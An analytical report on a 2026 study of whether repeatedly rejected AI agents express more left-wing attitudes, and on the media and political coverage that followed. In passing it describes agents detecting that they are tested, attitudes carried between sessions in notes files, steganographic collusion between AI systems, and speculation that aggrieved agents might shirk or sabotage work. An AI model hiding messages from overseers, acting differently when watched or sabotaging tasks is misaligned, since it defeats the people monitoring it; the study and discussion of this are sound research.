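# Media and political reaction to the 2026 study of overworked AI agents and Marxism

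## What the experiment did and found

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* tests how the work people give AI agents affects the political attitudes the agents express. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, set up to carry out a task over many steps. Andrew Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen published the study on the newsletter platform Substack on 26 February 2026, without peer review. They found that agents expressed slightly less faith in the system they worked in after a manager repeatedly rejected their work without explanation. One of the three models they tested also expressed more support for unions and redistribution. Many people know it as a May 2026 study because a Wired article on 13 May brought it worldwide news coverage. Commentators on the right and the left took it as evidence for very different things.

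Much of that commentary concerned the title's reference to Marxism. Marxism, a body of theory begun by Karl Marx in the nineteenth century, explains politics and history through the conflict between those who own the means of production and those who must work for them. It holds that material conditions shape people's ideas more than the reverse, and that capitalism will give way to common ownership. Mint's *Can AI agents of the world unite?* applied the first of these claims to the experiment. An essay in The Wire, an Indian news site, objected that Marxism is a theory of capital accumulation, crises and historical change, not just complaints about overwork. The objection is fair as far as the measurements go, because the researchers surveyed agents on six topics, including unions and inequality, and an ordinary social democrat could take the left-wing side on most of them.

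### The authors and their post

Hall is a professor of political economy at Stanford Graduate School of Business and a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at the same university. Late in 2025 Hall launched Free Systems, a research lab that publishes a new piece of work every week, according to Gilson's (2026) interview for the school's website, *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*. Imas is a professor of behavioural science, economics and applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth. The research database RePEc lists Nguyen, an economist, at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne. The post appeared in both the Free Systems newsletter and Imas's own, Ghosts of Electricity.

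Two of the three have ties to AI companies. Hall disclosed consulting income from Meta, Forum AI and the crypto arm of the investment firm a16z. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has introduced Imas as Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes one of the models in the experiment.

The idea came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Nguyen told Fortune that a few agents there had talked about Marxism and that other agents had upvoted them heavily (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*). The usual explanation was that the models had absorbed left-leaning academic writing. Nguyen suspected that the work mattered too, because agents do a great deal of it and receive none of the reward, and a model might connect that situation with a Marxist view of the world.

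Imas defended publishing on Substack, telling Lichtenberg that by the time a journal prints a paper, the models in it are out of date. That is true of most journals, but publishing on Substack also meant that no referee questioned the study's design or wording before the findings began to circulate.

### The set-up

In each session the researchers told a model that it was "Worker C" on a four-person text-processing team and that its job was to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and another 320 in a follow-up on memory. Their instructions contained no political ideas. They varied the job in four ways.

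| What varied | The versions |
|---|---|
| The work | Light condition: the manager accepts the summary quickly and gives clear, specific feedback. Grind condition: the manager rejects adequate work five or six times, adding only that it still falls short of the rubric. |
| The pay | All four workers receive the same; or pay differs by performance; or it differs by a coin flip; or a human-operated system receives more. |
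| The manager's tone | Collaborative and respectful, or curt and hierarchical. |
| The stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced". |

Hall, Imas and Nguyen tested all 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions of the job, with an average of 115 sessions each. Because rude managers, unfair pay and threats appeared in both the grind half and the light half of the sessions, any difference in answers between the halves was probably caused by the work.

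The experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of unfairness. Agents in the grind condition did more rounds of work, and their summaries were also rejected arbitrarily, since the first version had been good enough. Agents in the light condition did less work and got useful feedback. A version with many rounds and honest, specific criticism would have helped to tell the two effects apart. The word "overwork" in the title also overstates the workload, which was five or six revisions of a summary.

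After the task, each agent learned how the manager had divided the credits and then filled in a political survey. It covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, labour unions, meritocracy (the belief that rewards follow merit) and what AI companies owe their models. Answers ranged from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers also had the agents write tweets and op-eds about their experience, and counted political words to see which ones distinguished the two halves.

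### How far the attitudes moved

Agents in the grind condition questioned the legitimacy of the system more than agents in the light condition did. The authors put the raw differences at about 2% to 5% along the 1-to-7 scale and call them "not large". If the percentages refer to the scale's full six-point range, the average answer moved by between 0.12 and 0.3 of a point, which is too little to notice on a single survey form.

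The authors nevertheless call the differences "quite meaningful" in standardized terms, and they cite a Cohen's d of −0.6 for Sonnet, the largest they found. Cohen's d is a measure of effect size. It divides the difference between two group averages by the spread of answers within the groups, which statisticians measure as the standard deviation:

d = (average in the grind condition − average in the light condition) ÷ standard deviation

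The minus sign means the grind group scored lower on legitimacy. A small shift in the average answer can produce a moderate d when answers within each group vary little. In a made-up example, the average falls from 4.0 to 3.7, a shift of 0.3 points. If answers within each group typically spread by 0.5 points around their average, d is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 in size. If they spread by 1.5 points, d is only 0.2.

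By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the paper's phrase "medium to large" is correct. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.6 means that about 73% of agents in the light condition expressed more faith in the system than the average agent in the grind condition. But the convention comes from research on people, who disagree with each other a lot, whereas repeated runs of one model on one questionnaire often give similar answers. A narrow spread of answers raises d even when the averages are close. Sonnet's stated opinions did not change much, and the figure is good evidence only that the work affected what Sonnet wrote.

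The study also describes its estimates as conservative because the treatment was weak. A hundred pointless revisions might shift a model further than six, but the experiment tested only six, so this remains a guess.

Among the legitimacy questions, responses differed most on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring", which agents endorsed more strongly after the grind than after the light work. This difference does not show whether the average agent in either group agreed with the statement.

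After grinding work, Sonnet also expressed more support for redistribution and labour unions, more criticism of inequality, and a stronger belief that AI companies have a duty to treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed none of these changes, so the results that most resemble left-wing politics in the everyday sense come from only one model. Sonnet was the least progressive of the three models to begin with, which may have left it more room to move. It also went through three independent runs, and more sessions make a small difference easier to detect. The post offers neither explanation.

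The passage with these results is short and plain. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced most of it in *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* and advised readers to read the whole post for its caveats. The authors wrote more freely when discussing what the findings imply. There they describe agents under arbitrary management producing outputs "that look remarkably like class consciousness", including support for collective organisation and scepticism of meritocratic excuses for inequality. That description is about agents in general, but the change on unions appeared only in Sonnet, and the authors report no change on meritocracy in their summary of the results.

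The tweets and op-eds were consistent with the survey. Among politically relevant words, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the most distinctive of the grind condition, meaning that they were relatively more common in those texts, though they may have been rare in both sets.

### Pay, tone and the threat of shutdown

Hall, Imas and Nguyen found no big differences in attitudes according to how the models "were treated or compensated", and they name the nature of the work as the key driver. This surprised them. Nguyen told Lichtenberg that they had expected unequal pay to matter, since most people know the feeling of working hard to make somebody else rich. Even inequality decided by a coin flip, which they single out as the only form that merit could not justify, made no large difference.

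Half of the agents received the warning about being "shut down and replaced" and half did not, so the design allows a clean estimate of the threat's own effect. The written results do not report one. The word "treated" in the results may refer to both the threat and the manager's tone, or to tone alone. Either way, readers have no basis for concluding that fear of shutdown turned the agents against the system.

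### The notes files

A language model normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so any effect a bad session has on its answers ends when that session closes. Developers often get round this by having an agent record what it has learned in a notes file, called a "skills file" in the study, which later sessions read at the start. The 320-session follow-up tested whether attitudes could pass from one session to another through these files.

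In the first stage, agents went through the same working conditions as before and then wrote a note of two or three paragraphs. The researchers asked them to imagine a future instance of themselves in a different setting and to record the most important things they had "noticed, learned, or realized". In the second stage, new agents received these notes and did the job only in the light condition. On average, those with a note from a grind session expressed more radical attitudes than those with a note from a light one.

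The notes rarely mentioned politics. They almost always described the working conditions, which was apparently enough to influence the next agent's survey answers. In one note, quoted at the top of the post about the study, a Gemini 3 Pro agent told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to appeal or talk to management. If there were none, the successor should "simply execute the task as given".

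The follow-up provides only limited evidence. The researchers say they kept it smaller and more preliminary than the main experiment to save money, and they give no figure for the carry-over. They also asked for something different from what a business would normally want in a working notes file. Such a file holds tips for doing the task better, but this one invited reflections on the session for use in some other setting, and reflections on a session of unexplained rejections are likely to mention the rejections. The follow-up did not test whether complaints would also appear in an ordinary file of working tips, which matters more in practice because the researchers warn companies that nobody audits those files closely.

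### The authors' own caveats

Hall, Imas and Nguyen write that they do not claim the agents are conscious or that their "radicalization" is equivalent to a human's. They accept that the agents are in a sense role-playing, since a model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing produces what a person stuck in such a job might say. Imas's copy of the post at one point puts the word "preferences" in quotation marks and notes that they are meant as a caveat. Critics later made role-play their main objection, and the three replied that a persona can matter in practice whether or not it reflects anything real in the model.

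They also warn against sweeping conclusions from "one early study", given how much the models differed, and report clear signs of situational awareness in some of the agents' writing, meaning that a model detects it is being studied. This caveat comes near the end of a long post but deserves more weight. The scenario's purpose is easy to guess from its fictional team, absurd manager and subsequent questionnaire about unions, and a model that detects the purpose may give answers to fit it. One reader commenting on Imas's copy raised this worry and sensibly added that the effect could also work in the opposite direction. In a later post, *Things Are Getting Stranger*, Hall's lab reported that its agents sometimes detect its tests in other projects too.

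The experiment's largest gap is that it did not test whether agents act on the views they express. It measured survey answers and short pieces of writing, and the researchers write only that agents "may be more likely to shirk or even sabotage tasks" if they think a system unfair. Hall went further in March, telling Lichtenberg that there was "no gap" between what agents say and what they do, but he promised to test this in follow-up work. That test was still to come when Gilson's interview appeared on 19 June. Hall gave the example of an agent that summarises the news for its user every day, and asked whether the summary would change if the agent became more Marxist.

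## How a newsletter post became a worldwide story

The study's first readers were the subscribers of two newsletters. The economist Tyler Cowen excerpted it for a larger audience at Marginal Revolution before the end of February. Fortune published Lichtenberg's article on 7 March, nine days after the post. Infobae published a Spanish version, *La sociedad necesita una reestructuración radical* (2026), on 12 March, and Hall was the guest on SHIFT's podcast episode *What Does It Mean if AI Agents Turn Marxist?* (2026) on 25 March. Little seems to have happened in the next seven weeks.

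On 13 May the technology magazine Wired published Will Knight's *Overworked AI Agents Turn Marxist, Researchers Find*. Wired also made a video about the study. By 15 May the product site Gadget Review had published a report, Myle's *Stanford Study*. On 16 May Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, posted on X that "Stanford researchers found that overworked AI agents began embracing Marxist views". A Greek report, LiFO's *Έρευνα Stanford*, embedded that post.

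BirGün's Turkish report, *Baskı altında sürekli çalıştırılan yapay zekâlar Marksizme yöneldi*, was online by 17 May. Blaze Media's *Researchers discover AI bots turn into Marxists*, which credited Britain's Telegraph, appeared in the United States on 18 May. By 23 May, the website of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo had published *Quando l'Intelligenza Artificiale scopre la lotta di classe*. The Wire described the mood on social media as a mixture of delight, panic, irony and memes.

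ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning 'Marxists'. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026), an Indian report, called the work a May 2026 study with results "pending publication", though the results had been public since February. Futurism credited Wired with the first report, although Fortune had published its article more than two months earlier.

### Fortune's account

Lichtenberg's article draws on interviews with all three researchers. It opens with worry about jobs, after an essay by Citrini Research had predicted a hollowed-out white-collar economy. Lichtenberg asked whether the "ghost in the machine" might turn out to be a slacker, or even a Marxist. The rest of the article is as much about the researchers as the agents. Hall, who once advised Nick Clegg at Facebook, described the three as "AI-pilled faculty members" who had turned all their research towards AI and would not wait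 for "the creaky journal system". They got to know each other by reading each other's newsletters and trading comments on X. Imas called this a "Twitter-Substack brotherhood".

The project also began with a post, when Hall asked on X what the Marxist talk on Moltbook was about. In the exchange that followed, Nguyen suggested giving agents different kinds of work to see what happened. Lichtenberg mentioned that some critics dismiss Moltbook as a hoax. This criticism has little bearing on the study, because the researchers took a question from Moltbook but no data.

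Imas praised Substack to Lichtenberg for its speed, but publishing quickly did little for the public conversation. Most of it began eleven weeks after the post, when the models in the experiment were already becoming outdated.

Lichtenberg's Fortune article is more careful than its headline, which has AI "resentfully telling its masters" that society needs restructuring. He reported the weak effect of pay and tone and the study's caveat about role-play, but not how small the shift was. The only indication of size is Nguyen's comment that the effects were "statistically significant and sizable".

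### Where the language came from

Why should a language model respond to a bad manager with talk of unions and capitalism? The three researchers gave Lichtenberg different answers.

Hall attributed the agents' Marxist language to Reddit, the discussion site. AI companies train their models on large amounts of text from it, and many of its users assume capitalism is to blame for the miseries of modern life. By Hall's account, a model given a grinding task writes in the style of threads where people complain about grinding jobs. Lichtenberg cited the forum "antiwork" as an example and disclosed having worked on a team that covered it during the pandemic.

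Imas declined to attribute the models' language to any single source. The models were trained on roughly all human writing, and nobody can tell whether a given phrase comes more from Reddit or from a textbook on the revolutions of 1848. Imas said that with that much data and such a complicated network, "it's truly a black box".

Nguyen cared less about the source of a model's views than about its situation. In Nguyen's view, a model has absorbed many worldviews, and unrewarded work brings out the one that best fits that situation.

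Hall's and Nguyen's explanations could both be true, since Hall's concerns where the model learned the language and Nguyen's concerns why the model uses it. Neither fits the results very well. Nguyen's depends on the missing reward, but the experiment found no large effect of pay. People on forums like antiwork, the source Hall suggests, complain about low wages and rude bosses at least as much as about repetitive tasks, so one would expect unfair pay and curt managers to have affected the agents too if those threads were the source. Neither explanation makes clear why only Sonnet became more favourable to unions, when all three companies presumably train on much of the same public web.

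Imas's cautious view is therefore the most defensible, although it offers no basis for predictions. Testing the Reddit explanation would require comparing models trained with and without Reddit data, but these researchers used three finished commercial products.

### Wired's account

Knight's Wired article is much shorter. It opens with a joke about inequality and quotes the agents heavily, including some of their tweets from the experiment. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote, "Without collective voice, 'merit' becomes whatever management says it is." A Gemini 3 agent concluded that tech workers need collective bargaining rights.

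These lines are livelier than anything in the survey results, but they are single examples from an experiment with thousands of sessions. They show what an agent can write under such conditions but don't indicate how often agents wrote it.

Hall's explanation had changed a little since March. In the version that Futurism quoted from Wired, Hall did not mention Reddit and hypothesized that repeatedly telling a model its answer is inadequate, without saying how to fix it, pushes the model into the persona of someone in a very unpleasant workplace. This claim is safer than the one Hall made to Fortune because it does not depend on which texts the model learned the persona from.

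Hall also told Wired about more tightly controlled follow-up experiments, needed because some agents had seemed to realise they were in a test. "Now, we put them in these windowless Docker prisons," Hall said. Docker software runs a program in a container, separate from the rest of the computer, so an agent there has less to look at besides its task. BirGün reported that the remark spread widely on social media.

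Wired's article focused mainly on control. In remarks that ThePrint repeated, Hall said he expected agents to do more and more work that people could not fully monitor, and wanted to "make sure agents don't go rogue when they're given different kinds of work". A similar worry had appeared earlier in Fortune, but only near the end of a long article, where Hall guessed that agents that voice such views will also act on them.

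### Why the story spread in May

There is good evidence that Wired set off much of the May coverage. Neither of the two tweets appears in the Substack post or Lichtenberg's article, but Futurism, ThePrint, LiFO, BirGün and Myle all include both. Three of these outlets also kept or corrected what looks like a slip in the Gemini tweet. Myle printed it as "shows they tech workers need collective bargaining rights", Futurism put square brackets around "tech workers" to fix the grammar, and ThePrint changed "they" to "that".

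Futurism, ThePrint and BirGün also share a mistake, which is a good sign that they drew on a common source. All three say that working conditions grew harsher as the experiment went on, but the researchers assigned each session one fixed combination of conditions. *An overloaded AI demands tariff negotiations, starts to complain about inequality*, an article on the German gaming site Mein-MMO, credits Wired as its source.

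Other reports drew on different sources. Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* is based on the researchers' post and correctly notes that tone and pay had little effect. In May, beppegrillo.it repeated Nguyen's loose comparison of the notes files to "intergenerational trauma", which Fortune had printed in March, so the older article reached some new readers too.

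It is much harder to explain why Knight's article led to a wave of coverage and Lichtenberg's did not. The headlines are probably not the reason, since both included the word "Marxist" and Fortune's was more lurid. A sudden public worry about jobs is not a very convincing explanation either, because Lichtenberg was already writing about that worry in March.

Knight's Wired article may have spread further than Fortune's because it was easy to rewrite. It was short and had quotations that other sites could copy in a few minutes, as they did. But Fortune also had a striking quotation, an agent's protest that "We are not just disposable code", and other sites did not repeat it as widely. Wired may also have more readers among the editors of technology sites, who quickly picked up the story. Luck may explain some of the difference too. Polymarket's post probably helped the story spread, but it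 cannot have started the coverage, because Gadget Review had published its report the day before.

Few of the people who heard about the study liked or commented on the original post. In October the copy on Free Systems had 33 likes and four comments. Likes undercount readers, because most people who follow a link from a news story have no Substack account, but Wired's article became the usual reference. As late as 8 November, *Free Robot Labour!* (Hughes, 2026), a podcast episode on a Marxist book about AI, linked to Knight's Wired article but not to the study.

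### The warning about unsupervised agents

Hall's remark about agents going rogue summarized an argument that all three authors had made in a February post. The argument starts from a forecast that agents will work for longer and learn more on the job. The post cited an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks agents can complete alone had been doubling roughly every seven months. It also pointed to companies developing models that keep learning after release.

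A business using such agents would put thousands of them into different jobs. One might handle customer complaints while another drafts marketing copy. If working conditions affect what agents express, these two will come to express different views without anyone intending it. The authors write that such a business is in effect running thousands of alignment experiments at once "with no visibility into the results". Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what the people responsible for it want.

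Drift would matter most in work that calls for judgement. The authors' examples are deciding an insurance claim, shortlisting job applicants, drafting a budget and arbitrating a commercial dispute. These tasks all leave some room for opinions about who deserves what. An agent that has taken on the persona of an aggrieved worker might handle them differently, which would affect the applicant or claimant whether or not the agent has any real attitudes.

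The argument depends on different jobs pushing agents in different directions, but the drift doesn't have to be left-wing or large. A shift of a few per cent, if it carried over into decisions, would be impossible to notice in any one decision but could still skew a great many.

Notes files make the problem harder because they can carry the drift into later sessions. The researchers say that even a close reading of the files might not be enough, and they mention earlier cases of "steganographic collusion", in which AI systems hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. Heavy filtering could remove the hidden or political material but might also remove the lessons that make the notes useful.

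This part of the warning persuaded at least one critic, a reader who commented on Imas's copy of the post. The reader rejected the comparison with human class consciousness but called the finding about notes files "the genuinely important part". Text that passes between agents without human review is a problem for any business, whatever one thinks of the agents' politics.

Developers now try to align a model before they release it. The authors propose "continual realignment", in which people would also keep checking agents while they are in use, looking at the tasks they do and the notes they leave, much as employers survey their staff. They also suggest that good management practices may need to extend to agents. Some of this would be worth doing even if the political finding turned out to be wrong, because an agent that redoes adequate work five times for no stated reason wastes its owner's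 money.

The weak step is the one from opinions to decisions, which is untested. "Go rogue" also suggests open disobedience, but the Gemini note at the top of the February post ended with an instruction to the next agent to do the task anyway. Lichtenberg and ThePrint both quoted from that note but left out its ending.

### Stanford's profile in June

On 19 June, five weeks after Wired's article, Stanford's business school published Gilson's interview with Hall about the work. The interview is mostly about using AI to improve democracy, for instance through agents that help people vote or monitor local government for them. One of the six questions is about the overwork study, and Gilson introduced it by saying that the post had received a lot of attention. Gilson summarized the study soberly, saying that overworked agents adopt the attitudes of disgruntled human workers.

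Hall again presented the study as a question of whether people can trust agents that work around the clock without constant monitoring. Hall also repeated the Reddit explanation, but now combined it with the persona hypothesis, saying that the overworked agents had adopted the persona of "the typical Reddit user who is very skeptical of American capitalism".

This account was less precise than the February post. Hall told Gilson that the grinding work "really moved their attitudes quite a bit". That is defensible for Sonnet in standardized terms but hard to reconcile with the post's description of the raw differences. Hall also described the grinding tasks as "uncompensated", although the researchers had varied pay separately. The interview does not mention that the change on unions appeared in only one model, and it does not name Imas or Nguyen.

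Hall argued that AI companies change their products so quickly that slow, closely evaluated studies need to be accompanied by faster ones, in which researchers use AI to help them meet "some minimal standards of rigor". The lab writes for AI companies and governments as well as other academics.

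## Conservative commentary

The study reached right-leaning readers within days of Wired's article, through Britain's Telegraph and then Blaze Media, an American conservative company. The finance site ZeroHedge republished an essay on the study from American Greatness, a pro-Trump online magazine. On 27 May, The American Minvra's blog post *Overworked AI Agents Turn Marxist* accused socialists of turning the study into propaganda.

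A conservative who distrusts the result might say that language models learn from left-wing writing, that AI companies tune their models to lean left, or that the study presents Marxism too favorably. These views are independent, and the evidence for each is different.

### Blaze Media's news report

Andrew Chapados, who covers politics, sports, gaming and entertainment, wrote the Blaze Media article, headlined "Researchers discover AI bots turn into Marxists — if you make them do this". He opened with the irony that AI agents are a product of capitalism yet lean towards communism under certain conditions. Futurism made a similar joke at the expense of capitalists who had hoped automation would rid them of unions and strikes.

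The word "communism" overstates the survey's results. Agents answered questions about topics such as redistribution and labour unions, which exist in every capitalist democracy.

Most of the article is a straightforward account of the experiment, with some slips. Chapados cited the Telegraph for the details that agents called their work "unfair" and later disagreed with the statement "society is fair". He also put "Marxism" in quotation marks and attributed that framing to the researchers, which is reasonable, since they chose the title.

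Blaze placed links to two of its other stories between the article's paragraphs, and these were more political than the article itself. One was about the left's "Cesar Chavez problem", a reference to the farm workers' union leader. In the other, headlined "Right out of the Marxist playbook", the Catholic bishop Robert Barron criticised the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Neither headline has anything to do with AI. An editor or a piece of software presumably matched them to the article by topic, and a reader scrolling past them would see the experiment as part of a running story about the American left. Chapados named no politician and did not accuse any company of building a left-wing model.

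Blaze also displayed a line from the study on its own near the top: "The conditions of work shape political consciousness." In the Free Systems post, these words end a longer sentence about the history of industrial capitalism, and the researchers then suggest that the same dynamic continues when machines do the work. The line resembles Marx's 1859 statement that people's social existence determines their consciousness, but "shape" is weaker than "determine", and many social scientists who reject Marxism would accept that a person's job affects their politics.

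Chapados told readers that they had no reason to fear chatbots "banding together to demand wealth redistribution", because the agents were playing a role based on their training data and their answers did not indicate genuine beliefs. Chapados then warned that a bot leaning far to the left would probably apply its views to other tasks, citing the notes files as an example, though the experiment did not test for this effect. The two claims are compatible because a model might have no beliefs and still write differently in its next job, which is close to what the researchers argue. The most conservative of the news reports was therefore closer to the researchers' position than its headline suggests.

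### The American Minvra's attack on the socialist reading

The American Minvra is the blog of Dominique Montoya-Johnson, who writes about religion, philosophy and the history of republicanism. By republicanism he means an older tradition of self-government by citizens who put duty and virtue before their own interests, not the politics of the Republican Party. His hero is Giuseppe Mazzini, the nineteenth-century Italian nationalist. He considers socialism and rule by wealthy experts a false choice. He argues that each side needs the other, because oligarchs pose as the defence against socialist chaos and socialists treat anyone who defends property as a friend of the oligarchs. The essay is firmly anti-Marxist, but it also condemns "populist authoritarians", so it is not plainly conservative.

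Montoya-Johnson was replying to an X account called Power to the People, which had posted that billionaires pushed AI to save capitalism, only for AI to tell them that capitalism was trash. He wrote that this "is actually not what is happening" and called the work a narrow simulation that others had sensationalised. He also correctly dated it to February, which few people did by then.

He attributes the answers to the models' training text, which includes many Marxist critiques of labour from universities, the media, unions and literature. A model cast as "Worker C" in a miserable job produces the words most likely to follow such a scenario in that text, and those words are often left-wing. On this view, the answers reflect what people have often written about work, and socialists who celebrate them are mistaking common claims for true ones.

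Montoya-Johnson then cited *The Poverty of Historicism*, in which the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued against "historicism", the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Popper reasoned that what people know affects history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will know in the future, because anyone who could would know it already. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. Montoya-Johnson regards "repetitive work leads to proletarian awakening" as one of these supposed laws, and the experiment as a model repeating it when prompted.

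Popper's argument works well against the post on X, which treats a survey of chatbots as a sign of where history is heading, but badly against the experiment. Popper accepted predictions of the form "under these conditions, expect this result", provided that someone could test them and find them wrong. His main complaint about the Marxists of his day was that their prophecies could fit any outcome. Hall, Imas and Nguyen made testable predictions and reported that one of them failed. They expected unequal pay to change the agents' attitudes, but found no big difference.

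The essay's use of Friedrich Hayek is shakier. Hayek, an economist, argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that attempts to plan a whole economy therefore end in coercion. Montoya-Johnson extends this to neural networks, arguing that it is a mistake to treat a complex system as a simple machine that should give predictable moral answers under harsh conditions. But he is very confident about why the network wrote what it did, and nobody should be if a trained network is that complex. Imas, who called the network a black box, was closer to Hayek on this point.

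He also cites Ludwig von Mises, another economist of the same school, for the idea that intellectuals resent markets, and adds that "trained systems" fall back on anti-market rhetoric for the same reason. Mises, who died in 1973, was writing about people. A model that used such rhetoric by default would do so after both pleasant and unpleasant work, so this tendency would not explain the difference the researchers measured between the two.

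Much of the rest is about Mazzini, the history of communist regimes, and Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on human dignity and AI. The gulags are a serious argument against Marxism, but they don't help explain why a language model used the word "unionize" in a tweet.

### Whether political bias explains the result

Companies build a chatbot in two broad stages. They first train a model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it, or adjust it further, to answer questions the way the company wants. The claim that models absorb left-wing writing is about the first stage, and the claim that companies push them leftward is about the second.

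The researchers accept the general premise that models are ideologically biased. Writing on Free Systems, they treat this bias as a known problem before describing their experiment.

A constant bias cannot produce the change they found. Suppose that a model's training gives it an average score of *b* on some question, and that grinding work adds *e* points:

difference between the conditions = (*b* + *e*) − *b* = *e*

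The same model with the same training answered after both kinds of work, so the comparison removes its general lean. If the starting point *b* is 3 and the effect *e* is 0.2, the difference is 0.2, and it is still 0.2 if *b* is 5.

For bias to matter, then, the training must also affect *e*. Montoya-Johnson's argument meets this requirement because he says the training text links drudgery in particular with left-wing complaint. His explanation is respectable and very similar to the researchers' own, that the agents took on the personas of people who do grinding work, and to Hall's comments about Reddit. Montoya-Johnson and the researchers differ far more on tone and politics than on mechanism.

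Still, the weak effect of pay counts against the Marxist version of this explanation, as it does against Nguyen's. Marx's theory of exploitation holds that the owner keeps part of the value the worker creates. One version of the job came fairly close to that, since a human-operated system received more credits than the agents did. A model reciting Marxist critiques of labour should have reacted to this unequal pay at least as strongly as to a sixth round of revisions. If the agents were borrowing from anything, it seems to have been complaints about pointless work by people who may not have read Marx.

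#### The problem of Sonnet

Claude Sonnet 4.5 started as the least progressive of the three models and moved the most. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the companies are to blame, because if leftward tuning caused the reaction, one would expect the model furthest to the left to react most strongly.

The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only three models. Even if a model's starting point were unrelated to how far it moved, the least progressive model would have a one-in-three chance of moving the most. A critic of the AI companies could reasonably set Sonnet aside as a single case.

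Such a critic could also point out that "least progressive" does not mean conservative. The post compares the models only with each other, not with voters, so all three may sit to the left of the average American. The other two models' scores may also have had less room to rise, since a model that already averages 6.5 on support for unions can gain half a point at most.

A more interesting reply is that Anthropic may have trained Sonnet to hold back political opinions it had picked up from its training text, and that a long, bad session wore down that restraint. This would explain both the low starting point and the large movement. But a conservative who accepts this explanation has to give up the claim about tuning, at least for Sonnet, because it implies that the model's left-leaning opinions came from the training text and that the company tuned it towards the centre.

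#### Evidence from before and after fine-tuning

Older research offers evidence on which training stage produces a model's usual political lean. *How Chatbots became Political* describes political tests that David Rozado gave to AI models well before any of the three in the experiment existed. The models differed more clearly from one another after fine-tuning, when their positions formed a bell curve centred to the left. None was extreme, but almost all preferred left-wing views to right-wing ones, and they tended to be more libertarian than authoritarian.

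That supports conservative complaints about tuning, and it counts against the idea that left-wing text alone makes chatbots left-wing. It does not show that anyone at the companies intended the result. Fine-tuning involves many small decisions, and staff who reward polite and considerate answers could shift a model's score on a political test without thinking about politics. *How Chatbots became Political* leaves open whether these workers are pushing an agenda.

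Rozado's libertarian finding also suggests that the experiment's main result, on legitimacy, need not be left-wing. A libertarian who has just dealt with an arbitrary manager may well lose faith in the system, and many supporters of Donald Trump would agree that "Society needs radical restructuring". Only the further changes in Sonnet, on unions and redistribution, are clearly left-wing.

The survey gave discontented agents mostly left-wing ways to express their discontent. Neither Chapados nor Montoya-Johnson raised this objection, though it is better than most of what they did say. The survey's six topics did not include immigration, taxes, government bureaucracy or contempt for liberal elites, which angry people also talk about. If grinding work had also made the agents more sympathetic to right-wing populism, the survey would not have recorded it, and the title would have been misleading.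 The tweets and op-eds could have revealed such a shift, since agents chose their own words there, but the two words the researchers single out from them, "unionize" and "hierarchy", give no sign of one.

A questionnaire covering both left-wing and right-wing grievances would do much to settle whether left-wing bias explains the agents' answers. If agents agreed more with both kinds after grinding work, then bad work would simply make models write like disgruntled people, and left-wing bias would explain little. If they agreed more only with the left-wing ones, Montoya-Johnson's explanation would look much stronger. Running the same test on a model before and after fine-tuning would help to show which stage of training was responsible. This would be difficult, because a model without fine-tuning often won't follow instructions or answer a survey sensibly.

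### Bias as a matter for government

Politicians on the American right had made an issue of language models' political leanings before the study. On 23 July 2025 President Trump announced an AI Action Plan and three executive orders, which aimed to make it easier to build data centres and other infrastructure, promote exports of American AI, and prevent "Woke AI" in the models that federal agencies buy. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, which is hostile to the whole plan, predicts that the order on "Woke AI" will in practice encourage developers to train models that praise Trump.

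The study raises a practical problem for the order. An agency that wants a politically neutral model will presumably question the model before using it. On such a test, Sonnet would have looked like the best of the three models, at least to an official worried about progressive bias, but its answers changed most after a few rounds of pointless revision. A single test at the time of purchase would miss this. The change was small, and nobody has shown that it affects an agent's decisions, so it is hardly cause for alarm, but agencies would have reason to repeat the test during use. This finding ought to interest conservatives more than anything else in the study, yet neither Blaze nor the American Minvra connected it with conservatives' existing worry about biased models.

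### Whether the study flatters Marxism

Montoya-Johnson's complaint about flattery has some basis in the researchers' wording. In their post on Free Systems, they refer to the "past trauma" of grinding work and suggest that by building machines to do our drudgery we may have recreated the dynamic behind two centuries of labour conflict. A shift of a few per cent is weak support for that suggestion. The workers in those conflicts needed wages to live and could strike to get them, whereas an agent summarising a document neither needs wages nor can strike. The researchers do not, however, claim that the agents are conscious. Hall is a fellow at the Hoover Institution, which is well known for favouring free markets, so he is an unlikely propagandist for socialism, although a person's employer is poor evidence about their argument.

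The American Minvra's main point is right. A language model's statements about the justice of capitalism are not evidence that capitalism is unjust. A model's output depends on its training data, so a model trained only on royalist pamphlets would defend the king.

But the essay then makes the opposite mistake by arguing that the experiment "just reveals training data bias, because Marxist economic analysis fails". Whether Marx's economics fails is a separate question from why an agent wrote a particular sentence, and tracing an opinion to its source does not refute it. If a model learned from textbooks that the earth goes round the sun, its saying so would also be a product of training data, but it would still be true.

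The appeal to training data also doesn't settle the argument. If human writing does link drudgery with radical politics, there must be a reason. Marx would say that people who do such work come to see society differently and write accordingly. Mises would answer that resentful intellectuals do most of the writing and attribute their own politics to workers who don't share them. Both explanations predict the same pattern in the text and the same behavior in a model trained on it, so one would have to study workers to choose between them.

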